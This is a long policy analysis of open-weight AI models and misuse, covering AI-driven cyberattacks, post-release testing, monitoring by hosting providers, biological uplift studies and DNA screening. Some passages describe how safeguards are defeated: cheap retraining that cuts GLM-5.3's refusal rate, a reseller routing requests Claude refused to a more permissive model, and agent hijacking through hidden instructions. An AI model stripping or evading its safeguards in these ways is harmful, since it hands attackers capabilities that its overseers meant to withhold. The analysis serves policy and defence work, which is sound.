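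The most important accident was a mistake in the router's configuration that let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into an internet-facing machine. The test therefore mainly measured what happens after an attacker gets inside, and it provides little evidence on the NCSC's first piece of advice, which is to reduce what attackers can reach from the internet. However, skilled people built and reviewed this network and still left a serious mistake in it, and most companies have probably made worse ones.

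GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so it could break into this network reliably, but this was a single, unusually small network with no cloud services or real users. The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested that model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model succeeded in 39% of attempts at "Hard" challenges but solved no "Elite" ones. OpenAI nevertheless rates Astra's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level. A model meets that standard if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, which is close to what AISI saw.

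A security team might have caught the models during a 15-hour attack, but many organisations don't have a team that would. Testers from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, took control of the Windows networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one organisation's team detected and contained the initial break-in, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). This suggests that a test range without defenders may be more realistic than it sounds, though two organisations are a tiny sample.

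The NCSC's claim that basic controls stop nearly all AI-driven attacks is true of the attacks so far, which mostly used weaker models against badly maintained systems, but it may not stay true for long. The agency expects open models to reach a level comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's during 2027. If they trail its November release by four to eight months, this would happen between March and July, though China's chip shortage could delay it. By then, organisations will need to be able to notice an intruder, cut off the affected machines and restore them from backups, because some intruders will get past the basic controls.

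### Who pays for the weakest links

The companies that sell AI models have made flaws much easier to find, but others do most of the work of fixing them. Volunteers are in the worst position. Even before Glasswing, open-source maintainers were receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, each of which takes time to check. Anthropic or an outside security firm confirmed about two-thirds of the serious flaws before reporting them, which spared maintainers some of that work. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic sent most of its reports on less serious flaws unchecked. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers deal with reports. But maintainers still have to write and test a fix for each confirmed flaw. Paying people to do that would probably improve security more than another search for flaws.

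Hospitals can remain vulnerable after a software fix is published. Microsoft released a fix for supported versions of Windows two months before the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Hospitals could have installed the fix on many of the affected computers, but some medical equipment runs old software that they can't safely update themselves. The NCSC's advice to replace or remove such equipment is correct, but a hospital can't just remove a scanner it uses every day. It can isolate the scanner from the rest of the network, which is cheaper than buying a new one but requires skilled staff.

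Small firms and local governments may have no security staff. They can avoid most of the security work by using software that updates itself and by letting a large provider host their email and files. They then depend on that provider's security, which is usually better than their own.

The British government has put £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. Blocking attacks could protect organisations that patch slowly, but finding more vulnerabilities will help them less because they already have known ones they haven't fixed.

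Infrastructure operators will also have to spend more of their own money, as the NCSC told them in November (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). An alliance of such operators advised chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how they would respond to an attack and recover (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). An operator that can't afford to protect everything needs to rank its assets anyway.

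Horne blames the weaknesses on decades of "doing tech on the cheap", with organisations running outdated systems and delaying upgrades to save money. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Liability would put the cost on the companies that can reduce flaws. But it would take years to affect equipment already in use, and lawmakers would need to exempt volunteers who give their code away, or many of them might stop.

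### Attack, defence and wide access

People who favour open release argue that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, so giving everyone a capable model makes software safer overall. Their critics reply that an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have left unfixed.

The reply describes the first step of an attack fairly well, but an intruder who gets in usually has to take many more steps unnoticed, and the defender needs to catch only one. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can remove many of those an attacker would have found. This works less well for software with so many flaws that each side keeps finding different ones, and it fails if the fix never reaches the user.

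The NCSC said in its annual report in November that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. In September, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, had argued that attackers can use AI more freely for now. These views are compatible because they concern different periods. An attacker loses little if his agent crashes a company's payroll system, but the company's own agent must not crash it. Until defensive agents are reliable enough to act alone, people have to approve much of what they do, which takes time.

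Software companies issued patches at record rates over the summer, and by early November officials had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC then reported a rise in AI-driven attacks, but those attacks relied on old weaknesses. Defenders have therefore gained most in well-maintained software, while attackers have gained most against organisations that neglect theirs. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber defences, are more pessimistic and warn that attackers are already moving faster than modern defences can (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*).

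The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest we have to a direct test of wide access. *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language blog article from October, reports Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for bans was weaker because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. Evidence from the South Korean bank attacks has since weakened his argument a little, although the attacker used DeepSeek for most of the work. A month was also too short to tell much, since attackers need time to adopt a new model and investigators need time to identify it. The record also doesn't show how many flaws defenders fixed with GLM-5.3, so nobody can yet say whether attackers or defenders gained more from its release.

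Fasano and colleagues criticise the model's release without strong safeguards, but accept that the model can also help defenders. It is most useful to those who have the staff to run it and can fix what it finds, such as a software company outside Glasswing. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that governments should combine openness with investment in society's readiness for misuse. For cyberattacks, that investment would most help organisations that wide access alone can't help. A hospital that takes a year to install a fix gets little protection from a free model that finds more flaws. If a restriction delayed the next such model by four months, attackers would get it four months later, but the hospital would be no better protected by then unless someone had paid for the repairs.

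## Monitoring models, hosts and attacks after release

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody else sees their prompts or its answers. Outsiders can still test the published model, and hosting providers can monitor customers who use it on their services. Companies that rent out computing power know who is paying, and victims may see what an attacker does inside their networks. Each of them sees only part of an attack. A hosting provider might notice a customer planning an intrusion without knowing the target, while the victim sees the intrusion but not which model the attacker used.

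### Testing models after release

Government tests can warn defenders that a new open model is dangerous, but the warning has often come after the weights.

| Model | Tester | Weights public | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | 27 July | Published 23 July, four days before |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June | Completed 8 July, 22 days after |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | End of August | Published 17 September, about three weeks after |
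| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | End of August | Published 29 September, about a month after |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | End of August | Published 30 October, about two months after |

Kimi K3 was easier to test early because Moonshot offered access to it for eleven days before publishing the weights. Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, the more dangerous of the two models, still came about three weeks after the weights were published.

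Japan's institute ran a whole exploit benchmark on GLM-5.3 for about $679, so the cost of computing is not the obstacle to testing. Officials sometimes withhold the results. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department's indecisive leaders left the results unpublished for months. He estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI the capacity to test Chinese models regularly.

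CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the CNAS report. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take over an AI agent. The assessment of Kimi K3 used only a small selection of tests and still took seven days from the model's announcement.

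A rushed test can also give false reassurance. With a three-day deadline, Japan's institute might have published its misleading first score for GLM-5.3. Testers could reduce this risk by presenting an early score as a minimum and revising it later. CAISI, for example, updated its Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August.

Even a fast test leaves defenders little time once the weights are public. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out perhaps a week or two before the attacks on South Korean banks, which were carried out partly with that model. A bank can't replace its old systems that quickly. Tests of closed models give a longer warning. When AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's results on 1 December, the NCSC issued new advice the same day, months before it expected open models to catch up. Testers still have to measure the open models to check such forecasts.

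### Modified copies

Test results apply only to the version tested. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees' report gives an estimate of $4,400 for cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The 95% seems high for a model that refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, so it was probably measured on more openly malicious requests. Findings about refusals can be out of date within days, but findings about hacking ability last longer because removing the refusals usually leaves that ability intact.

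Download sites can often trace even a retrained copy by comparing its weights with those of the original, because retraining tends to change the weights only slightly. If a company keeps its modified weights private and sells only a product built on them, outsiders have to infer the origin from the product's behaviour.

Governments could also count downloads of copies without safeguards, which would show whether interest in them was growing. The count wouldn't identify attackers, since security researchers download these copies too. It would also miss copies that people pass on privately.

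### Hosting providers

A hosting provider can see its customers' requests, so it may notice an attack in progress and interrupt it by suspending the account.

Large hosts seem to take little responsibility for the Chinese models they carry. Just Security found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model (DeepSeek-R1). Microsoft now states in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves safety evaluation to the customer. But a host can watch for abusive customers without testing the model, so the lack of testing doesn't show how well hosts monitor abuse.

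Nobody knows what share of use passes through hosts, because private copies leave no record. In October, Chinese models took the top three places by tokens processed on OpenRouter, according to a Reuters story on ChinaTechNews.com, so hosts do handle a lot of use. Attackers probably depend most on hosts or rented hardware when they use very large models such as Kimi K3.

### The September advisory

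The most detailed official advice on spotting abusive customers is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It covers Chinese developers that copy American models, not criminals who use open models to attack networks. The agencies accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also support the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, which Nathan Lambert had doubted because of the timing.

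The agencies say developers spread their requests over many providers so that no single one would see the pattern. The developers used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around regional limits, and services that automatically hide customers' details. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

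One of the models on the agencies' list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has public weights, so Moonshot could have copied it on its own machines without OpenAI seeing any requests.

The agencies recommend looking for copiers by checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Volume is less useful for identifying attackers. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Airbnb would use about 1.8 billion every day if each of its 330,000 daily customer-service tasks took 5,500 tokens.

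A host therefore has to look at what customers ask for. An attack framework may be fairly easy to recognise, because it sends similar instructions each time, along with scan results and commands for other people's machines. But a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, may send the same things.

The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the copies are less useful. Doing this to suspected attackers would be a mistake, because a defender wrongly suspected of being an attacker could miss an intruder by relying on a subtly wrong answer. A defender who was refused would at least know to find another tool.

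The agencies also recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries share information, which should work better against attackers. Several groups that CrowdStrike described switched between models, so each provider could see only part of their activity. Resellers would have to take part too, because a provider that serves a reseller may see only the reseller's account.

### False alarms, privacy and displacement

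Attackers are presumably a tiny minority of any host's customers, so even an accurate filter would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a filter catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 101 of every 10,000 accounts, and on average fewer than one of those would belong to an attacker.

If the host suspended every flagged account, it would cut off more than 100 legitimate customers for each attacker it stopped. Some of those customers might be security teams responding to an incident, as Hugging Face was in July. Staff could check each account before suspending it, but that might take too long, since the agent that attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure took full control in 12 minutes. A reasonable compromise might be to pause the most suspicious accounts automatically and have staff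 available to restore the legitimate ones quickly.

Checking accounts also takes away some of customers' privacy. Many companies choose open models to keep their data away from outsiders. A host could scan requests automatically and let staff read only the flagged ones, but with a filter like the one above, staff would mostly read innocent customers' data.

Some attackers will move from stricter hosts to laxer ones. The copiers' automatic switching shows that blocking one route may do little to hinder a determined user. If all the large American hosts applied the same minimum checks, attackers would gain nothing by moving between them, but they could still move to an offshore host or a private copy.

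### Rented computing power

A company that rents out hardware knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data goes in and out. But a cluster running Kimi K3 for a customer-service department looks much like one running it for an attacker when seen from outside.

Identity checks would therefore help more after an attack than during one. If a victim reports the address an attack came from, the rental company can look up the customer, suspend the account and preserve the machine's contents as evidence. This works badly if the customer used a false identity. According to the House report quoted by Smalley, Chinese developers got access to American models partly through "fraudulent accounts", and attackers can rent hardware the same way. An attacker can also run the model on one company's hardware and launch the attack from another's, so that investigators can trace the address to the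 attacking server but not to the model.

Checking everyone who rents even one chip would burden students and small firms for little benefit. A rule could instead apply only to people renting clusters large enough to run the largest open models. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3, which is less than a tenth of the 750 H100s at which November's export rule applies to data centres serving Chinese companies. A 64-chip threshold would probably still miss an attacker who ran the lighter version of GLM-5.3.

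### What victims can see and report

An AI agent carrying out an intrusion may send hundreds of thousands of requests, or move from one step to the next faster than a person could type. These are signs of automation, but not necessarily of AI, since ordinary scanning software is fast too. They also don't show which model the attacker used, because the model usually runs outside the victim's network. The victim has to remove the intruder whatever the model, but a government needs to identify the model to measure how much open models contribute to attacks.

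American incident reports aren't well suited to tracking attackers' use of AI. In August, the FBI asked victims of a Chinese-linked hacking group to report the date, time and place, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used, the company's name and a contact. That list, which appears in the American Hospital Association's notice *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), has no item for AI. The FBI could easily add one, but most victims could only guess at the answer. Investigators who recover an attacker's files can do much better, as CrowdStrike did in South Korea.

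The channels for sharing warnings already work quickly. The day after the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF) published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the hospital association passed it on. In September, WaterISAC, the American water industry's information-sharing centre, passed on the advisory about distillation within two days, in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

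The warning about a particular hacking group was more useful to its recipients than the warning about Chinese developers copying Claude. A hospital can search its network for traces of the group, but a water company can do very little about the copying, except perhaps reconsider buying a Chinese model.

One of the five groups of recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. 虎嗅网 reports that CNAS proposes alerts from CISA and a new centre for sharing information about AI threats. Existing centres, such as the water industry's, mostly serve one sector, so a new one would add most if it connected AI companies and hosts with the victims of attacks. A host might then learn that an address in a customer's requests belonged to a bank that had just reported a break-in.

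Some of what victims share will go out of date quickly. An agent can write new tools for each attack, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests, so a list of known malicious files may not catch them. Agents can also exploit software flaws that are missing from lists of known flaws. Bot Mutiny mentions attacks on East Asian universities in which, according to Amazon, agents running on the open-source framework Cairn found and exploited a flaw that was probably unknown until then.

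A framework's behaviour, such as the order in which it probes a network, may remain a useful warning sign for longer. But penetration testers use the same frameworks and would set off the same alarms. A small organisation without security staff can't check every alarm. Victims' logs may contain passwords or customers' details, but victims can usually share an attacker's addresses and methods without handing over the whole log.

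### Inventories and disclosure

The House committees also want companies to know which models they are running. Their proposals include the AI bill of materials and a standard for recording a model's origin. The committees found that lawful use is hard to track because a company can download a model without signing a contract with the developer.

An inventory would make that use visible, but it wouldn't detect misuse, because criminals won't file one. A victim's inventory is also unlikely to reveal an intrusion, since the attacker's model normally runs outside the victim's network. Inventories would mainly protect users. If testers found a backdoor in a version of Qwen, for example, a hospital could check whether any of its software contained that version.

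The disclosure plan that Reuters reported in November has even less to do with attackers. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the Reuters story on ChinaTechNews.com, the aim was to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule.

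John Moolenaar welcomed the plan as a step towards managing the risks. But according to Just Security, such labels are meaningless unless the government also publishes thorough tests of the models. A label alone would barely distinguish Airbnb, which runs a few Chinese models through American providers, from a company that sends its customers' data to a server in China. The government might also have Chinese models to disclose, since Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

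A company can also disclose only the models it knows about, so a firm that used Cursor could have unknowingly left out the Moonshot model that Composer 2 was built on.

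## Biological misuse and the limits of the cyber comparison

A company can often recover from a cyberattack by disconnecting the affected machines and restoring them from backups. A biological attack could kill people before anyone noticed it, and a contagious pathogen would keep spreading without further effort by the attacker. An open-weight model that helped with both kinds of attack might therefore be too dangerous to publish because of the biological risk, even if the cyber risk alone were acceptable.

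Defenders also need much longer to respond to a new pathogen than to a software flaw. A software company can send a finished fix to millions of machines at once, even if many organisations are slow to install it. Vaccine developers have to run safety trials, factories have to make every dose, and health workers have to give each one. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Western countries began mass vaccination that December. That was very fast for a new vaccine, but by then the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people.

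### Biological knowledge in open models

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the larger version on troubleshooting and on practical knowledge that biologists usually learn in the lab. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to Zhang, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By this measure, gpt-oss added little to what anyone could already download. The result doesn't show that open models had caught up in biology generally, because a test on which all the leading models score alike can't reveal a gap between them.

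Newer Chinese models also do well on such tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology experts wrote its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. On the 107 questions that don't require an image, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a second test, which covers laboratory work with human pathogens that worry biosecurity specialists, GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% and Kimi K3 60%.

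These scores don't mean the models are better virologists than the experts. The virology test measures knowledge, and its exact-match scoring gives no credit for partly right answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also warns that scores can be too high if a model's training data contained similar questions.

Governments have published less about Chinese models' biological abilities than about their hacking abilities. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, for example, covered only cyber, according to CAISI's summary. Officials may have good reason to keep biological results private, since a detailed account could help an attacker choose a model. But keeping them private leaves the public relying on figures like those in the Beam report.

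Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe how their team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, moved from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm. The answer is often unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Users could remove such safeguards from an open model.

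### From answers to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials they needed.

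Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI users did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks together that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

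The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The estimated benefit for the three core tasks together was 1.3-fold, about the same as for a single task. The trial therefore gave no sign that a small advantage at each step adds up over a long process, as one might expect when an attacker has to get through every step.

AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study with 57 participants, beginners who used AI were about four times as accurate as those who didn't. Laboratory work now seems to be the harder part for beginners.

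Hong and colleagues tested closed models from mid-2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had similar general ability to a closed model from December 2025, so the best Chinese open models are probably at least as helpful as those in the trial, and perhaps much more helpful. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. In an Anthropic study published in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote markedly better plans with AI than with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, who are most likely to succeed with a little help.

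### Amodei's argument and the replies to it

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that biological misuse is the most worrying kind. Killing on a large scale takes motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone who could make a dangerous pathogen today is probably a highly trained scientist with a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that an AI model could guide such a person through the process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

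He also thinks attackers have the advantage once a pathogen is released, because it spreads on its own while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. In Anthropic's statement of July 2026, he said this would take several years "in the best case" and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed COVID-19 vaccines. The first doses took less than a year, but several years is about right for vaccinating most of the world. He is more hopeful about cyber, where he thinks defence could keep up with attack if people invest in it, and where attacks are much less likely to kill.

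Sceptics reply that reading instructions doesn't give anyone practical skill. The history of terrorism supports them. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried and failed to carry out biological attacks before it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hong and colleagues tested something close to the technical support that Amodei describes, and found that it helped only a little.

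Amodei cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that AI might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial is consistent with a doubling but probably not with a tripling, at least for beginners. His stronger argument is that models keep improving. A 2027 model may recommend the right materials where a 2025 model recommended the wrong ones. Someone needs to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

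Amodei himself raises what he considers the best objection, that people who could use AI this way may not want to. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and takes months of patience. He replies that ideological terrorists can be very patient and that one success would be enough. Both points seem right. These drawbacks make an attack in any given year less likely, but no less deadly if someone carries it out.

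Another reply is that defenders can use AI too. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat. AI could help design a vaccine sooner, but it would do less to speed up trials and manufacturing, much as it finds software flaws faster than hospitals can install the fixes. The attacker's advantage also depends on what defenders have built beforehand. Clean air and good masks work against almost any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has identified yet.

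### Screening DNA orders

A would-be attacker also needs materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. But screening has mostly been voluntary, and no country legally required it, according to a 2026 article in the newsletter The Counterfactual. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing a sequence from a virus that had caused a deadly pandemic.

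The United States had a rule that covered only purchases made with federal research money, but the White House paused it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within 90 days. Legis1 (2026) reported that more than a year later, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether officials had finished the replacement.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. 王 (2026) explains in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it won't be fully in place until October 2027.

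Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he and other specialists pointed out several gaps:

- The policy covers only researchers with federal funding, and only in the United States.
- Some orders are exempt from screening.
- Laboratories can keep benchtop machines they already own, because the policy encourages manufacturers to take them back but doesn't require it.
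- The standards agency NIST has to make the system work quickly but has no guarantee of enough money.

The first gap matters most for misuse because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will screen everyone once they have to screen some customers. That is plausible because running two systems would be inconvenient, but a law would be more reliable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that Congress could extend screening to everyone and that legislative text already exists. One candidate is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would require the Commerce Department to regulate DNA synthesis security. Its sponsors are Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Tom Cotton.

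Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. That could spread screening without a treaty. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

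Even universal screening of DNA orders would leave other routes, since scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. Border checks offer limited help because American agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026). Screening is therefore likely to stop an unskilled person more often than a trained one with a laboratory, and unskilled people are the ones Amodei fears AI will help most.

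### Detection, protection and vaccines

If prevention fails, early detection gives people more time to respond. Many countries began testing sewage during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the United States has a national programme. Most of this testing covers a short list of known pathogens, so it could miss an unfamiliar one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could catch it, but far fewer sites do this because it costs more.

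Protective equipment is the simplest defence to prepare. At the start of 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million medical-grade respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require up to 3.5 billion in a year. Countries bought far more during the pandemic, but disposable masks expire, and replacing them is a recurring expense. Reusable respirators last for years, so a government could store enough for essential workers fairly cheaply. Few workers outside hospitals and hazardous industries have one.

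Air cleaning has also made only modest progress. Filters and better ventilation are widely available, and in 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published a voluntary standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings, but most existing buildings were designed to earlier standards. Amodei also wants more research on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Far-UVC products are on the market but still rare.

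Vaccine production is faster than it was before 2020 because developers can quickly adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal, not yet met, of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat, about a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took. The United States has since moved away from mRNA vaccines, ending 22 projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025. Even a 100-day vaccine would come too late for many people if the pathogen spread quickly, so masks and clean air are very important in the first months.

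None of these defences is complete, and most are less advanced than basic cyber defence. But they also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so even a government that doubts Amodei's argument would have good reason to pay for them.

### What biology changes about restrictions

Biology strengthens the case for withholding some models. In Commey's equations, if opportunistic misuse would do enough harm, withholding is the better policy no matter how quickly states find a substitute. A model that could guide an unskilled person in causing a pandemic would easily meet that condition. Wide access also brings fewer benefits in biology than in cyber. Thousands of companies need to find flaws in their own software, but few people need help with dangerous pathogens, and most of them work for institutions that a developer could vet.

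That argument applies to a model that gives much more practical help than those already public. Several Chinese open models have similar scores on the tests above, so withholding another model of similar ability would achieve little. Withholding would matter most for the first open model that gives a beginner reliable help in the laboratory. No published evidence shows that any model could do this by December 2026, but the best trial is more than a year old.

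A delay is also more useful if governments act during it. Open models trail closed ones in cyber by four to seven months. That is less than the 340 days the new American screening policy needs, and a programme to improve the air in public buildings would take even longer.

Some cases show how substitutes weaken a restriction in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve used Claude for research that could also support weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. One reseller's platform served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

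In another case, Anthropic's filters restricted a researcher to its weakest models, and the company believes this limited the help the researcher got. Refusals by a closed model can therefore work, as long as no permissive model is equally capable. Publishing the weights of such a permissive model would give everyone a permanent alternative.

A national ban on using Chinese models would do almost nothing to prevent biological misuse. Someone planning mass murder won't obey it, and a pandemic that started abroad would reach the country anyway. Removing the models from hosting providers might deter a few people, but probably fewer than it would for cyberattacks. Participants who had AI in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which takes far less computation than running an intrusion. Someone who sends so few prompts can use a slow private copy on much cheaper hardware.

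## Agreements on testing and release, including with China

Only a model's developer, or the developer's own government, can stop the weights from becoming public. Chip controls may delay a Chinese model, and a hosting ban may make it harder to find, but a foreign government that wants to keep a dangerous Chinese model private has to persuade its developer or Beijing. By December 2026, Chinese developers and Beijing had both taken small steps towards deciding model by model what to publish, though partly for reasons unrelated to misuse.

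### Tests before release

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would be used to find out whether openness adds to the risk and whether safeguards reduce it, and he didn't assume that open models would fail.

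A fair test of an open model has to cover how users could modify it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it retrained the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the result. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. In October 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that only nine of 857 apparently Chinese model releases had a public risk assessment before launch.

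Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. In Just Security, MacCarthy proposes a version that doesn't need China's consent. Every model, American or Chinese, would have to pass safety tests before anyone could offer it on the American market, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw. An industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers might run the tests, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, or a network of auditors run by CAISI might do so, as a bill in Congress proposes. MacCarthy points out that China already makes foreign and domestic developers pass a review before they offer a model to the Chinese public, so it could hardly object in principle.

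A developer that failed such a test could still publish the weights. The rule would affect that decision only if the developer wanted American customers. Moonshot does, because it seeks a share of what large hosting providers earn from Kimi K3. Zhipu would lose less, since it lets anyone sell access to GLM-5.3 without paying Zhipu.

Another Just Security article, by a former State Department official, proposes technical standards from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. NIST can't make its guidance binding, but cautious customers often adopt it and the government later writes it into contracts. Its rules for protecting sensitive information became compulsory for defence contractors this way. The proposed standard would measure how easily a model can be jailbroken, whether it contains backdoors and how closely it follows the Chinese Communist Party's political line. Much of this protects the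 model's users, and a model could score well on every measure and still be excellent at writing exploits. Including the political measure would also give Beijing a good reason to reject the whole standard.

MacCarthy would ultimately prefer a neutral international agency whose results every government accepted. Companies and governments would be reluctant to show such an agency an unreleased closed model. They would have much less reason to withhold an open-weight model, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. Giving testers the weights a few weeks early would do little more than delay the release.

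### Release in tiers

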